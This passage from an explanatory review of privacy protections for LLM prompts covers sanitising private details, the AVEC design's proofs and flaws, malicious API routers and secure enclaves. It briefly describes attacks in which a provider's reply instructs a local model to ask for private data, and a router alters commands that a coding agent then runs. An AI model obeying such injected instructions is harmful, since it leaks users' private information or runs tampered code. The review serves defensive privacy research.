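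The test favoured the observer in some ways. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, which sent each piece of text as soon as it was ready, and the software had to choose from a short list of known options. The six kinds of prompt, such as code, maths and summaries, also differed in form rather than subject. An observer might therefore be able to tell the request for Joan's letter from a maths problem, but the test does not show that they could tell it was about an illness. The researchers do cite earlier work that inferred topics, and even parts of replies, from encrypted traffic.

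Treating the provider as honest but curious also rules out a provider that tries to get more information from the local model. Its reply could ask for Joan's diagnosis or contain instructions that affect the local model's next request. PAPILLON gives the provider little opportunity for this, because the local model sends it nothing after the reply arrives, but an agent that runs for ten rounds gives it far more opportunity. Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC with hostile instructions in tool results, but none of the evaluations described so far tested a provider that actively sought private details.

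### Assumption 5: the answer is safe to merge

A harmful answer can come from the provider or from a router, a service that many developers use to reach cloud models and that forwards requests to several providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router decrypts each request and reply before passing it on, so its operator can read or change both. They cite a study that found routers abusing this access. A malicious router can alter a command that a coding agent then runs on the developer's computer, or steal passwords from the traffic.

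Sanitising limits what a router can read but does not stop it from changing the answer. For Joan's letter, the user would probably notice a strange reply before sending it. Software that acts on replies automatically has no such check. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a changed reply can affect a project's files as well as the text a developer reads.

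Restoring the original values can also leak them. If a reply contained a web link with [PERSON_1] in the address, the device would put Joan's name into the link, and opening it would send her name to whoever runs the site. Restoring values only in ordinary text would prevent this. Preempt, PromptGraph and PAAC all check or limit how values go back into an answer, but mainly to keep the answer correct.

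### AVEC: what it proves and what it simulates

*AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) states its assumptions more openly than most designs. It assumes a device free of malware and an honest-but-curious provider. It does not cover information that leaks through the device's hardware or details that the remote model memorised in training.

AVEC first decides whether the local model can answer a prompt alone. If not, its translation agent randomly replaces the names, dates and other entities it detects. The agent also records the settings it used, and the device checks this record before sending anything.

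Gaikwad proves three main points about this design.

- As in PRISM's formula, an entity with k possible values keeps its true one with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1), and no attacker can guess it more often than that. With ε = 0.05 and eight possible names, the limit is 13.1%, barely above the 12.5% for a blind guess. The proof treats all the values as equally likely at the start, so clues in the rest of the prompt could still help an attacker.
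- A fixed rule for when to consult the remote model cannot satisfy differential privacy if changing one private detail can change the decision. Anyone watching the connection can see whether the device sent something. AVEC therefore makes the decision partly random.
- Checking the record of settings cannot prove that the translation agent followed them. A dishonest one could declare the right settings and pass on the original text.

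The tests are much weaker evidence. Gaikwad simulated 30,000 queries for each set-up without running a language model. Fixed or random rules set each prompt's sensitivity, the local model's confidence, and the cost and speed of each answer. AVEC's stricter setting sent about two thirds of the queries to the remote model, but that figure mostly reflects the rules. Gaikwad acknowledges that the simulation does not measure how useful the answers would be.

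The formula for choosing ε also has problems:

ε = base × S × (1 − C) × F + noise

S is the prompt's sensitivity, C is the local model's confidence, and F shrinks as the session goes on. As in PRISM, the most sensitive prompts get the largest ε and so the weakest protection. The noise is also too large for the published settings, averaging 30 in size when the base is 0.05 or 0.10 and a user's total allowance is 1 to 2. The first prompt would use up the whole allowance nearly half the time, and in most other cases ε would be negative. The proof about replaced entities holds for any given ε, but a working system would need a different way to choose ε.

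### Secure enclaves instead of edited prompts

A secure enclave leaves the prompt unchanged and restricts who can read it. The enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system cannot read. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation, a signed statement from the chip that includes a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. The device sends the prompt only if the fingerprint matches the expected one.

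If a provider ran its whole model this way, the model could use Joan's diagnosis to write a better letter without the provider's staff being able to read it. *SpliTEE* (2026), which combines an enclave on the provider's servers with differential privacy, argues that sanitising always makes prompts less useful. This objection is fair when the answer depends on the private facts, but less so when a sanitiser only replaces a name.

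An enclave shifts the user's trust to the chip maker. Someone also has to inspect the software, because an attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless. Xie and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes extract secrets by physical means or by observing how the chip behaves. The provider also has to offer an enclave, whereas a user can sanitise prompts for any provider.

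Xie and colleagues' own system, AEGIS, uses an enclave to run only the part of a router that handles the text. That part has 851 lines of code, few enough to inspect, and adds about six milliseconds to each request. The router's operator can no longer read or change the text, but can still see its length and timing, and the provider still receives all of it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar design with a signed record that the client can use to check how the router handled a request.

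Enclaves could also protect the local model. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places an agent, its model and other companies' apps in separate enclaves on the user's device. This should stop other programs from reading prompts left in the model's memory. It would not protect text as the user types it, because the ordinary operating system handles that text first, and the researchers assume that the user trusts the operating system. The Arm chips needed for the design were not yet on sale, so the researchers used a prototype board. A chatbot reply from a very small model took 98 seconds, compared with 93 without the enclaves.

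Sanitising and enclaves work well together when they protect against different parties. With a router like AEGIS, the enclave keeps the prompt from the router's operator, and the sanitiser limits what the provider learns. An employer could run its sanitiser in an enclave so that its own administrators could not read the original prompts. If the provider's model runs in an enclave, sanitising is mainly a precaution in case the enclave fails or an agent passes private details to a website outside it. Sanitising a question about a drug interaction could remove facts the answer needs, so the user might reasonably rely on the enclave alone.
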